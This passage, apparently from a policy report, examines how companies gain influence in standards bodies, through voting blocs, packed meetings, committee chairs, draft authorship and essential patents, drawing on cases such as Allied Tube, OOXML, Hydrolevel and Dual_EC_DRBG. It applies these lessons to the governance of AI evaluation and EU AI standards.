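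A standard measure of voting power, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf developed in 1965, is how often a vote would change the result if everyone else voted at random. With a simple majority, the bloc's vote is decisive unless the five independents are unanimous, which makes it decisive in 30 of the 32 ways they can vote, or 94% of the time. An independent's vote is decisive only when the other four independents all oppose the bloc, which happens 6% of the time. If the four industry members voted separately, each of the nine board members would be decisive 27% of the time, so the independents lose most of their power when the bloc forms, even though they still hold a majority of the seats.

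Real board members read the same evidence rather than tossing coins, so most of them should oppose a bad proposal. But even if each independent had a 90% chance of opposing it, all five would do so only 59% of the time, and the bloc would win the other 41%.

Independents can regain their power by agreeing on a position before they vote. The table shows what happens if some of them vote as a bloc that is equally likely to vote yes or no, while the rest decide separately.

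| Independents who vote together | Bloc's chance of winning with five votes needed | Bloc's chance of winning with six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 in 32 | 26 in 32 |
| Two | 30 in 32 | 24 in 32 |
| Three | 28 in 32 | 20 in 32 |
| Four | 24 in 32 | 16 in 32 |
| All five | 16 in 32 | 16 in 32 |

When all five independents vote together on a simple-majority board, the bloc's four votes make no difference to the result, so the bloc wins only if the independents already agree with it.

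Coordination takes work, however. AI companies employ policy staff who can agree on a position before a meeting, while independent members may be academics with other jobs and little in common. Whoever appoints the independents can also make coordination harder by choosing people who rarely agree with each other.

### Three disputed votes

The board in this example has a fixed number of seats, but many standards bodies are open to anyone who pays a fee or attends. A company can therefore also add members to its voting bloc.

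*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, arose from a vote on the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. In 1980 the code allowed only steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed that the code allow it too. An expert panel approved the proposal and sent it to the association's annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

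Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion.

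The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, they cast only 29% of the votes, and without them the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to overturn the result because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury found Allied Tube liable for $3.8 million, before the automatic tripling of damages. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube had no immunity for packing a private standards meeting, even though governments would later adopt the code. A company could still try to persuade the association with technical arguments. The case also shows the limits of a balance rule, because a balanced expert panel would have done little to help Indian Head if an open meeting could still overrule it.

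Countries voted in the dispute over Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's file format for Word and Excel documents. An industry group, Ecma International, submitted OOXML to ISO and IEC on a fast track that skipped the usual committee drafting. ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Governments were starting to require open standards for their documents, so both sides had a lot of money at stake.

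The first ballot on OOXML closed in September 2007, under the same thresholds that ISO and IEC use today. OOXML got 17 of 32 votes from P-members (53%) but needed two-thirds. Of the 69 countries that voted for or against, 18 (26%) voted against, and one fewer would have kept OOXML within the 25% limit.

Roughly ten countries had become P-members shortly before the ballot, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before its vote, and the committee voted yes. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining, and said this was a mistake by one person. The Swedish standards institute cancelled the result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

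Ecma then proposed changes in response to the comments, and delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to discuss them. National bodies had until the end of March to change their votes. This time OOXML got 24 of 32 P-member votes (75%), and only 10 of 71 countries (14%) voted against it. ISO and IEC published the standard later that year, after rejecting appeals from four countries.

It is hard to tell how far lobbying changed the result. Some countries may have switched because Ecma had dealt with their objections, although critics complained that the delegates in Geneva had approved most of the changes without discussing them. IBM also lobbied, against OOXML. But the Swedish case shows that a company can recruit allies on a national committee even though only countries can vote at ISO.

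The IEEE 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband, gave votes to individuals rather than companies, so a company could have as many votes as it had people in the room. Intel and Motorola complained that Qualcomm and its allies had too much control over the group. In June 2006 the IEEE standards board suspended all of the group's work until 1 October, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The group's chair had been consulting for Qualcomm.

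IEEE replaced the group's officers and required participants to declare their affiliations. In July 2007 it gave each organisation a single vote, so a company could no longer gain votes by sending more engineers. IEEE approved the standard in 2008, after most of the industry had chosen other technologies.

These cases don't show how often companies pack committees. People know about them because somebody sued, complained or went to the press, and quieter attempts may have succeeded. But it matters that the objectors, Indian Head, IBM, Intel and Motorola, were all competitors that stood to lose money and could afford a long dispute.

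### Why the EU moved some ETSI decisions to national bodies

ETSI's critics worried that its ordinary voting rules could give large companies a great deal of power even without packing a meeting. The European Commission's *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (2022) said that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing the entire stakeholder community. The Commission was especially concerned about standards that it requests to support EU law. If a company follows one of these standards, its product can be legally presumed to meet the law's requirements, so votes at ETSI could affect what the law demands in practice.

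The Commission also objected that ETSI had refused its request for a standard on including Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, in smartphones. European Business Review reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, blamed "undue influence" from non-European companies. ETSI's director-general replied that ETSI had turned down no other request in more than 30 years, and had refused this one because of its scope and timing. A Commission spokesperson pointed out that the committee had many non-European members, but that doesn't show why they opposed the request. The Commission's complaint about voting weights is stronger, because it rests on ETSI's rules and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

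The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) took these votes away from companies. Since 9 July 2023, when the Commission asks ETSI, CEN or CENELEC for a standard, only representatives of national standardisation bodies can decide:

- whether to accept the request
- whether to start the work items needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

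The Commission cannot send requests to an organisation that breaks this rule. Companies can still help draft the requested standards, and ETSI's members keep their weighted votes on ETSI Standards and ETSI Guides, which have a lower status than European Standards.

CEN and CENELEC already had national voting, but some of their members are outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. CEN-CENELEC (2023) explained that the reserved decisions belong to the EEA's national members. For requested standards, CEN and CENELEC now count votes twice, once for all members and once for EEA members only. If the results differ and discussion does not resolve the matter, the EEA members' vote decides.

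EU lawmakers justified the change by arguing that national bodies are "best placed" to protect the public interest. They gave no evidence for this in the regulation, and the Swedish vote on OOXML is a reason to doubt it. Companies also sit on the national committees that decide how a country will vote. A company that wants to win at ETSI now has to persuade several of those committees, which is probably harder than casting its own vote but still possible.

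ETSI (2022) welcomed a stronger role for national bodies in accepting and refusing requests, as long as international companies could still help prepare standards. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a technology trade association, credited part of ETSI's success to direct participation by companies and wanted the standards organisations to stay free to choose their own governance. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, warned that the EU could ruin a successful system by trying to control it. Their concern is reasonable, since a national representative may know less about a radio protocol than the engineers who designed it, but those engineers can explain the protocol without having the final vote.

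The rules may soon change again, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law that the 2022 regulation amended, as Adach noted in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and let other standards organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Companies vote directly in some of those organisations, so giving those organisations a larger role could bring company votes back into work that supports EU law. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three European groups called for stronger representation of small businesses.

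### What carries over to AI evaluation

In a body like the one Hassabis proposed, companies with a large minority of board seats, as in the nine-seat example, could win most votes unless the independent members worked together. FINRA's public governors hold a majority, but they too can outvote the industry only if enough of them vote together.

AI companies would not always vote as a bloc, though, since Google and Anthropic might be glad to see OpenAI's new model fail. They would have more reason to vote together on rules that affect them all, such as how much the tests should cost or which smaller competitors have to take them. The figure of 31 in 32 is therefore a better guide to votes on general rules than to votes on a particular model.

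Competition may also offer less protection than it did in the three disputes. A manufacturer defended plastic conduit and could show a court how much money it had lost. A weak test that suited every company on an AI board would have no such opponent. The people it put at risk would have no seat on the board and might never hear about the vote.

Much less of this applies to UK AISI and CAISSI, where companies have no known vote. A balance rule or a higher voting threshold would not stop a developer from withholding access, and giving companies non-voting seats raises other problems. Voting could still affect these institutes indirectly, because companies may be able to vote on NIST's zero drafts, or influence how their countries vote, once the drafts reach private standards bodies. A developer could therefore help decide which test methods become the standard, even without a vote on CAISSI's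 findings.

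## Expertise, attendance and who writes the draft

Most members of a standards committee vote on a text that a handful of people wrote. A company that employs some of those people may get what it wants into the text before the ballot opens, so counting votes can miss much of its influence.

### Hearing about a project in time

A company can influence a draft only if it knows that someone is writing one. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts. They note that governments gave such private bodies more authority partly because public regulators often lacked the expertise and resources to write the rules themselves.

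Büthe and Mattli argue that money and technical skill are necessary for influence but not sufficient. A company also needs to hear about a project while its scope is still open, and it needs a national representative who will press its case. Objecting late is difficult, because each draft settles questions that the other members don't want to reopen.

Büthe and Mattli's main evidence is a contrast between product standards and accounting rules. Most European countries have a single well-organised national body that tells companies about new ISO and IEC projects and carries their views back. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard about new projects late. In accounting, the US had one powerful standard-setter, while Europe's system was fragmented. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies that use product standards, as well as hundreds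 of senior financial managers. European firms reported more success with product standards, and American firms with accounting rules.

American companies' wealth and skill did not differ sharply between the two fields, so this is good evidence that timing and representation matter. But only firms answered the survey, and they were judging their own influence. The survey therefore helps explain why some companies beat others, but is less useful for predicting how a consumer group would fare against them.

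The largest AI companies can avoid the American handicap by joining the national body in every country where they have an office. Newcomers without that reach can wait a long time for basic information. A member of one nonprofit told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents of Europe's AI standards committee (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

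### Who sits on the AI committees

That committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. It is writing the standards that companies will use to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or education. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all send people to the committee, although the standards are not tests of frontier models.

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had one person each, while Microsoft and IBM had four.

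The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in finding a high figure. Its method was also rough, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members. The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from conference pages. They could not confirm every membership, and the Commission put the total number of experts at more than 200. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but there might be one, since a consultant has more to gain than a civil servant from advertising committee work.

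The European Commission accepted at the time that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, in its February 2026 reply to an official inquiry, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had begun that survey in March 2025.

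Both counts could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. If Corporate Europe Observatory hadn't counted consultancies as corporate, the corporate share would have been 38%. The Commission didn't explain in its reply who counts as independent, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. Some consultants probably work for themselves, but people inside the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay others to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them.

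Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asking the Commission how many members represented industry. The Commission answered that it had no official statistics. Even the officials who can log in to the committee's platform see only which national body appointed each expert.

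The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI developers and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts, but publishing each expert's employer would not exclude anyone. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

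A membership list would not show who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and that at most five write them. Most of the listed members of these national committees already come from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two people from civil society among the 89 members of Britain's committee. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee, where branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

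The number of people a company sends also matters in the working groups that write the drafts, even without a formal vote. One expert described how people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point. The expert later realised that they all had the same line manager. A convenor who doesn't know this could easily mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

### What it costs to take part without a vote

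EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. They can attend meetings and argue their case, but they cannot vote. Their annual EU funding ranges from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. This has to cover their work on standards of every kind, from toys to medical devices. The Commission says the funding offsets most of the organisations' costs, but civil society representatives told Corporate Europe Observatory that it often falls short. ETUC's representative described following the meetings and collecting comments as a full-time job.

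Even so, the four organisations have more say in JTC 21 than their lack of a vote suggests. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that handles some of the main standards the AI Act needs, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Several other nonprofits attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, which had about 200 registered participants, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts but did not know whether the improvements would survive the national votes.

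Few of the nonprofits can follow the work to the international level. ISO and IEC have their own AI committee, SC 42, and some companies send the same people to both committees. Members of JTC 21 sometimes announced that they would discuss a file at SC 42, where many of the nonprofits had no seat. Corporate Europe Observatory found no membership figures for SC 42, so it cited a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%. That study is too old and too general to show who sits on SC 42 today.

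### Chairs, editors and the first text

In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. A convenor decides when a group has reached consensus, and an editor turns its discussions into wording. JTC 21 was borrowing from seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, and six of the seven editors worked for companies.

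Companies also have an advantage when a committee asks for contributions before it has a draft. A large developer can submit its existing internal policies on testing and risk. Other members then spend their time amending the company's text. If the final standard resembles what the company already does, the company has less to change.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, shows how a text written for one committee can influence another. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. But ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental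 rights. Under the ISO definition, a company might have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit.

The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21's members then agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required it. The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. By December 2025 a separate European standard on quality management had become the first of the requested AI standards to reach public enquiry, the stage at which anyone in a member country can comment.

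Critics can defeat an early draft, but they needed several advantages to defeat this one. The Act gave them a definition to compare the draft with. The Commission decides whether a finished standard gets legal force, and it told the campaigners that it was involved "much more than usual" (European Commission, 2025). In the US, CAISI has no comparable statute that sets out what a frontier model must be tested for. If a developer's definition of a dangerous capability enters one of NIST's zero drafts, critics will have to argue against it on its merits.

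In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start of the Act's high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support tools were ready. Under such a rule, a company could postpone its own obligations by prolonging an argument in committee. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that they suspected large companies of delaying on purpose, but they offered no proof, and drafts also run late for ordinary reasons. The Commission has kept the power to write "common specifications" itself if a standard is missing or inadequate. Its October 2026 proposal would clarify when it can use them, The Brussels Times reported.

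### How two officers used a boiler code against a rival

Chairs can have a great deal of power even after a standard is finished, because somebody has to explain what it means. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that most US states have made law. The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a device that included a time delay.

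John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay would satisfy the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin because he was the chairman. Hardin, who had helped write the question, drafted an answer implying that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. ASME sent the answer on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

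Hydrolevel later got ASME to issue a correction, but customers stayed wary. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, although ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

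The other members of the subcommittee had no chance to object to the first answer, because ASME's procedures let the chairman reply alone to an unofficial inquiry. Balanced membership would therefore have made no difference. An AI standards body would get many such inquiries, for example about whether a slightly modified model needs a new test. The answers could be worth a lot of money to a developer's rivals, and the companies planning the Standards Authority have not announced who would write those answers.

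### When nobody checks the expert

Outsiders can sometimes challenge a biased interpretation by reading the code themselves. Challenging a claim is harder when it rests on specialist knowledge that only one participant has, or that the others assume it has. NIST learned this from a standard for generating random numbers.

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. It was much slower than the others and relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the NSA had supplied without showing how it chose them.

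The generator keeps a secret number, s. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the resulting point's x-coordinate. To get its next secret number, it multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of that point. This is safe as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see the output and try each possibility for the missing 16 bits, of which there are only 65,536, until they find the point sQ. They then multiply it by d:

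d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so they can predict everything it produces from then on, including encryption keys.

Cryptographers at the company Certicom described this trapdoor in a patent application in 2005, before NIST published the standard. Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated it at a conference in 2007. NIST still kept Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard, and advised against using it only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents describing efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST removed the algorithm the following year. No public evidence proves that the NSA knew d, but the agency was in a position to know it, and users could not rule this out.

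In July 2014, NIST's outside advisory committee published a review in which the experts it consulted concluded that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's judgement instead of its own. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and that it keep better public records of how it reaches decisions. They did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA, which employs some of the world's best cryptographers.

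The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its motives differed from a company's. But the weakness it could exploit was NIST's, and an AI evaluator would have the same weakness if it had to trust a developer's explanation of why a model failed a test. The 2014 remedy is expensive in AI, where evaluators compete with developers for the same few specialists.

The case is also a good argument for including companies on committees. People who worked for Certicom and Microsoft found the trapdoor, and NIST's mistake was to leave their warning unanswered. A committee closed to industry would have had fewer people able to spot the trapdoor.

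### Why a committee needs developers' engineers

A standard written only by people outside the industry could easily be unworkable. It might require a measurement that nobody can make reliably, or a test that takes longer than the interval between two versions of a model. The Commission told JTC 21 in Copenhagen that the committee's delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, and the working group on datasets was asking for more contributions. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements, which engineers who build the systems can help with.

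The shortage is likely to be worse for frontier models than for most of what JTC 21 covers. But a committee can still use the knowledge of developers' engineers by asking for data and comments on drafts, while someone else decides on the wording. The EU tried something close to this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can voluntarily follow the code to show they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers how developers should evaluate them, so it is closer to government AI evaluation than anything JTC 21 is writing.

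The independent experts who chaired the work, including Yoshua Bengio, published a first draft in November 2024, two more by March 2025 and the final code that July. The chairs also held workshops with model providers, which other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the providers would do most of the work, but this was an exaggeration, since the chairs wrote the drafts. Its *Coded for Privileged Access*, published later that year, argued that the arrangement had given large technology companies privileged access and had weakened the rules.

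The Commission replied that the code was addressed mainly to providers, who would have to carry it out. The Act supports this distinction by allowing the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Lawmakers as well as officials therefore chose to give providers extra access. That makes the access lawful, but the chairs still heard the providers' objections in meetings where no other participants could respond.

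The drafts changed in ways that providers wanted. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to address. By the third, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify.

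Providers did not get everything they wanted. Under the final code, developers should still bring in independent external evaluators unless their model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often if evaluators stay scarce.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the workshops. Providers also sent written comments, the US government lobbied against the code, and some of the chairs may have believed that a shorter list of severe risks would produce better evaluations. The Commission also needed companies to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Even without private meetings, the chairs would have had to consider which wording might stop companies from signing.

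## Whether standards outcomes favour established companies

The changes to the EU's code of practice suited the model providers, but a single case cannot show how much of the change they caused. Economists have tried to get around this problem by comparing thousands of patents and votes to see whose technology ends up in standards. Much of their work is on mobile phones, because companies in that industry declare which of their patents each standard relies on.

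### What an essential patent is worth

A patent is standard-essential if nobody can make a product that follows the standard without using the patented invention. If engineers can comply in some other way, even an expensive one, the patent isn't essential. The owner of an essential patent can therefore ask every manufacturer that follows the standard for a licence fee.

In the early 1990s owners could also use these patents to keep competitors out. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) describes research by Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen on GSM, the second-generation mobile standard. They argue that Motorola's patents, helped by its alliances with Nokia, Ericsson, Alcatel and Siemens, essentially blocked Japanese equipment makers from the European market. After the disputes over GSM, ETSI began to require its members to make a reasonable effort to disclose essential patents. It also asks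 owners to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and if an owner refuses, ETSI tries to change the standard to avoid the patent. Nearly all formal standards bodies now have similar rules.

Essential patents save their owners money. *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011) cites an estimate that makers of 3G phones paid licence fees of about 12% of a phone's wholesale price. A company with a strong patent portfolio could swap licences with other owners and pay about 8%. On a phone with a wholesale price of €200, a newcomer without patents would pay about €24 and the established company about €16.

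### Involvement and technical value

Bekkers and colleagues wanted to know whether patents become essential because the inventions are good or because their owners help to write the standard. They compared 752 American patents that companies had declared essential to W-CDMA, the most successful 3G standard, with 9,562 patents drawn at random from the same technical classes and period.

To measure a patent's technical value, they counted the later patents that cited it and divided that number by the average for patents of the same year, because older patents have had more time to be cited. To measure involvement, they counted the work items that the patent's owner had supported at the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the international body that developed the standard. A work item is a project to write a new part of the standard or add a feature. At least four companies must support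 it, and 3GPP expects them to help with the drafting.

Patent citations and the owner's support for work items both mattered. The declared patents had on average 2.2 times the normal number of citations for their year, compared with 0.9 times for the comparison group. Their owners had supported an average of 16 work items, compared with seven for owners in the comparison group.

Involvement, measured by work items, mattered more than citations. Bekkers and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a declaration when the others stay the same. In the version with the most controls, an increase of one standard deviation in citations raised the odds by about a third, while the same increase in work items raised them by about three-quarters. The effect of work items was larger with fewer controls. The results were similar when the researchers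 replaced work items with a company's voting weight at ETSI.

Qualcomm is an important exception. It owned 208 of the 752 patents, more than any other company, yet it was not active in the standards body when the members chose the underlying technology. Qualcomm had developed that technology for mobile phones, and its patents were cited far more than most. A company with a good enough invention can evidently get it into a standard without sitting on the committee. When the researchers left out Qualcomm's patents, the link with technical value weakened and the link with involvement strengthened.

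The study's main weakness is that companies decide for themselves which patents to declare essential. ETSI doesn't check, and proving that a patent is not essential means comparing it with a standard that may run to thousands of pages. A company that helps draft a standard knows the text well and may be quicker to spot, or to exaggerate, the relevance of its own patents. The measures of involvement are also imperfect. Companies with more technical ability may support more work items, and voting weight partly measures company size because it rises with turnover.

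### Why attendance doesn't prove influence

A more general problem with studies of this kind is that companies with relevant technology have more reason to attend, so their success might have nothing to do with their attendance.

Suppose two companies each own 100 telecommunications patents of equal quality. Company A works mainly on 3G, and 60 of its patents concern problems that the 3G standard has to solve. Company B works mainly on landlines, and only 20 of its patents do. The committee ignores who attends its meetings and adopts the better half of the relevant inventions, so A gets 30 patents into the standard and B gets 10. A also sends more engineers to the meetings because it has more at stake. A researcher would find that A got three times as many patents into the standard as B with patents of the same quality, even though A's engineers had influenced nothing.

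This could explain part of what Bekkers and colleagues found. Their comparison patents came from broad classes such as multiplex communication and speech processing, and many could never have been essential to a 3G standard. The researchers controlled for how specialised each owner's patents were, but a company can specialise in something the standard doesn't need. It is less likely that the involved companies just had better patents in general, because the correlation between work items and citations was only 0.02.

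Companies also choose which standards body to take their technology to. Leiponen describes a study by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, which found that companies could avoid concessions to users, such as free licences, by going to a friendlier one. A high success rate at one body may therefore show only that companies went where they expected to win.

In *Why Do R&D-Intensive Firms Participate in Standards Organizations?*, Baron, Li and Nasirov (2019) compared the memberships of the world's largest corporate investors in research with their spending, patents and trademarks. They try to explain membership, which is useful because other studies treat it only as a cause. Gandal and colleagues (2004), whose preliminary results Leiponen also summarises, found a link from activity in standards bodies to later patenting, and none in the other direction. That makes it harder to argue that companies join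 only because they already own the patents. But a company might also patent more after attending because its engineers learned what problems needed solving.

Leiponen found that most companies in 3GPP's working groups were not there to shape the outcome, and suggested that they were probably there to learn from the leading companies. So even a complete membership list is weak evidence of influence.

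### Patents filed just before a meeting

The timing of patent applications is better evidence that companies use meetings to their advantage. In *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2013) studied the first 77 meetings, held over more than 12 years, to develop W-CDMA and its successor, LTE. They identified more than 14,000 patents, including those of the 939 attendees and others from people who did not attend.

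The rate at which companies filed patents they later claimed as essential was much higher during or just before standards meetings than at other times. The patents filed around meetings also had considerably lower technical value. *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015), the published version of the research, reports that many companies applied for a patent of little merit just before a meeting and then sent its inventor to negotiate the invention into the standard.

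Some of this timing has an innocent explanation. A company that makes an idea public before applying for a patent can lose the right to one in Europe, so an engineer with a proposal has good reason to file before presenting it. The patents' low technical value is harder to explain. Committees have to settle many small details, and a patent on a small detail will attract few citations even if the standard needed some solution to the problem. But if the committee could have chosen an unpatented solution, the patent added a licence fee for everyone else without any benefit.

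Kang and Bekkers found that the practice was highly concentrated among certain types of company, especially vertically integrated ones and the leaders of the previous standard. Vertically integrated companies in this industry make phones or network equipment as well as developing the technology. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that incumbents use the process differently from other companies, but it does not show whether they were more skilled at it or just had more inventors to send.

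### Allies outside the committee

A company can also prepare for a meeting by finding allies. During the 1990s and early 2000s, many 3GPP members joined dozens of industry consortia in related fields. Leiponen argues that these consortia let a company build support for a proposal before it reached 3GPP, and settle disagreements with important partners in private. This could speed up 3GPP's work. But a small company outside the consortia might first see a proposal when it was already too far along to reopen.

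In 2005 Leiponen found that companies with dense connections to other members through consortia were more influential in 3GPP, after controlling for size and patents. She warned that her data covered a single point in time and could not show whether the connections caused the influence. Companies that were already influential might have been invited to join more consortia.

*Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) tries to separate the effect of a company's contacts from that of its technology. It follows companies over time and uses two events that changed their connections: a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian companies. A merger gives a company contacts it did not choose one by one, without changing its technology. If the company's results in 3GPP, the mobile telecoms standards body, then improve, the new contacts are a more plausible cause. Leiponen found that taking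 part in consortia increased a company's contributions to new specifications, and that contacts made there helped with requests to change specifications already in progress.

The design gives much stronger evidence than a simple correlation would, although companies have some say in whether their consortia merge. The study measures success inside 3GPP. A well-connected company's proposal might have been the best one available, and the study does not show that users or smaller companies were worse off.

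The result is relevant to AI because the largest developers already meet in the Frontier Model Forum. They could agree on a test method there before a NIST task group or a new standards body discusses it. Leiponen recommended that policymakers keep consortia open to everyone in the industry and make sure small companies can afford the fees.

*Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron and Gupta, 2018) describes a newer database that could support better tests. It covers 3GPP's members, meeting attendance, chairs, work items, contributions and votes. With such records, a researcher can check whether a committee accepts more of a company's proposals in the few months after one of its employees becomes a chair than in the few months before. The company's general technical strength would affect this comparison less, because it is unlikely to change much in that time.

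### Companies that gain from delay

An established company may not want a new standard if it is doing well under the current arrangements. *Do Ties Really Bind?* (Ranganathan and Rosenkopf, 2014) examined 9,120 votes by 135 companies in 241 ballots between 1994 and 2008. The ballots were held by three American subcommittees that write standards for connecting disks and other devices to computers. Each company had one vote. The subcommittees had to respond to objections even when a ballot had enough votes to pass, so a few companies could slow a standard down by voting anything other than a plain yes.

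Ranganathan and Rosenkopf collected news reports of the companies' alliances and sorted the alliances into two kinds. Some were for developing new technology, such as an agreement between IBM, Siemens and Toshiba to design future memory chips. Others were for selling existing technology, such as one between Seagate, which makes disk drives, and Adaptec, which made the controllers that connect them to a computer. An alliance like Seagate's is valuable partly because there is no common standard that would let any company's drive work with any company's controller.

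Companies with many sales alliances opposed standards more often, while those with many research alliances opposed them less often. A company that was central to the sales network and peripheral to the research network was about three times as likely to withhold a plain yes as a company in the opposite position. When the researchers combined the two kinds of alliance, they found that being well connected had no effect on how often a company opposed standards.

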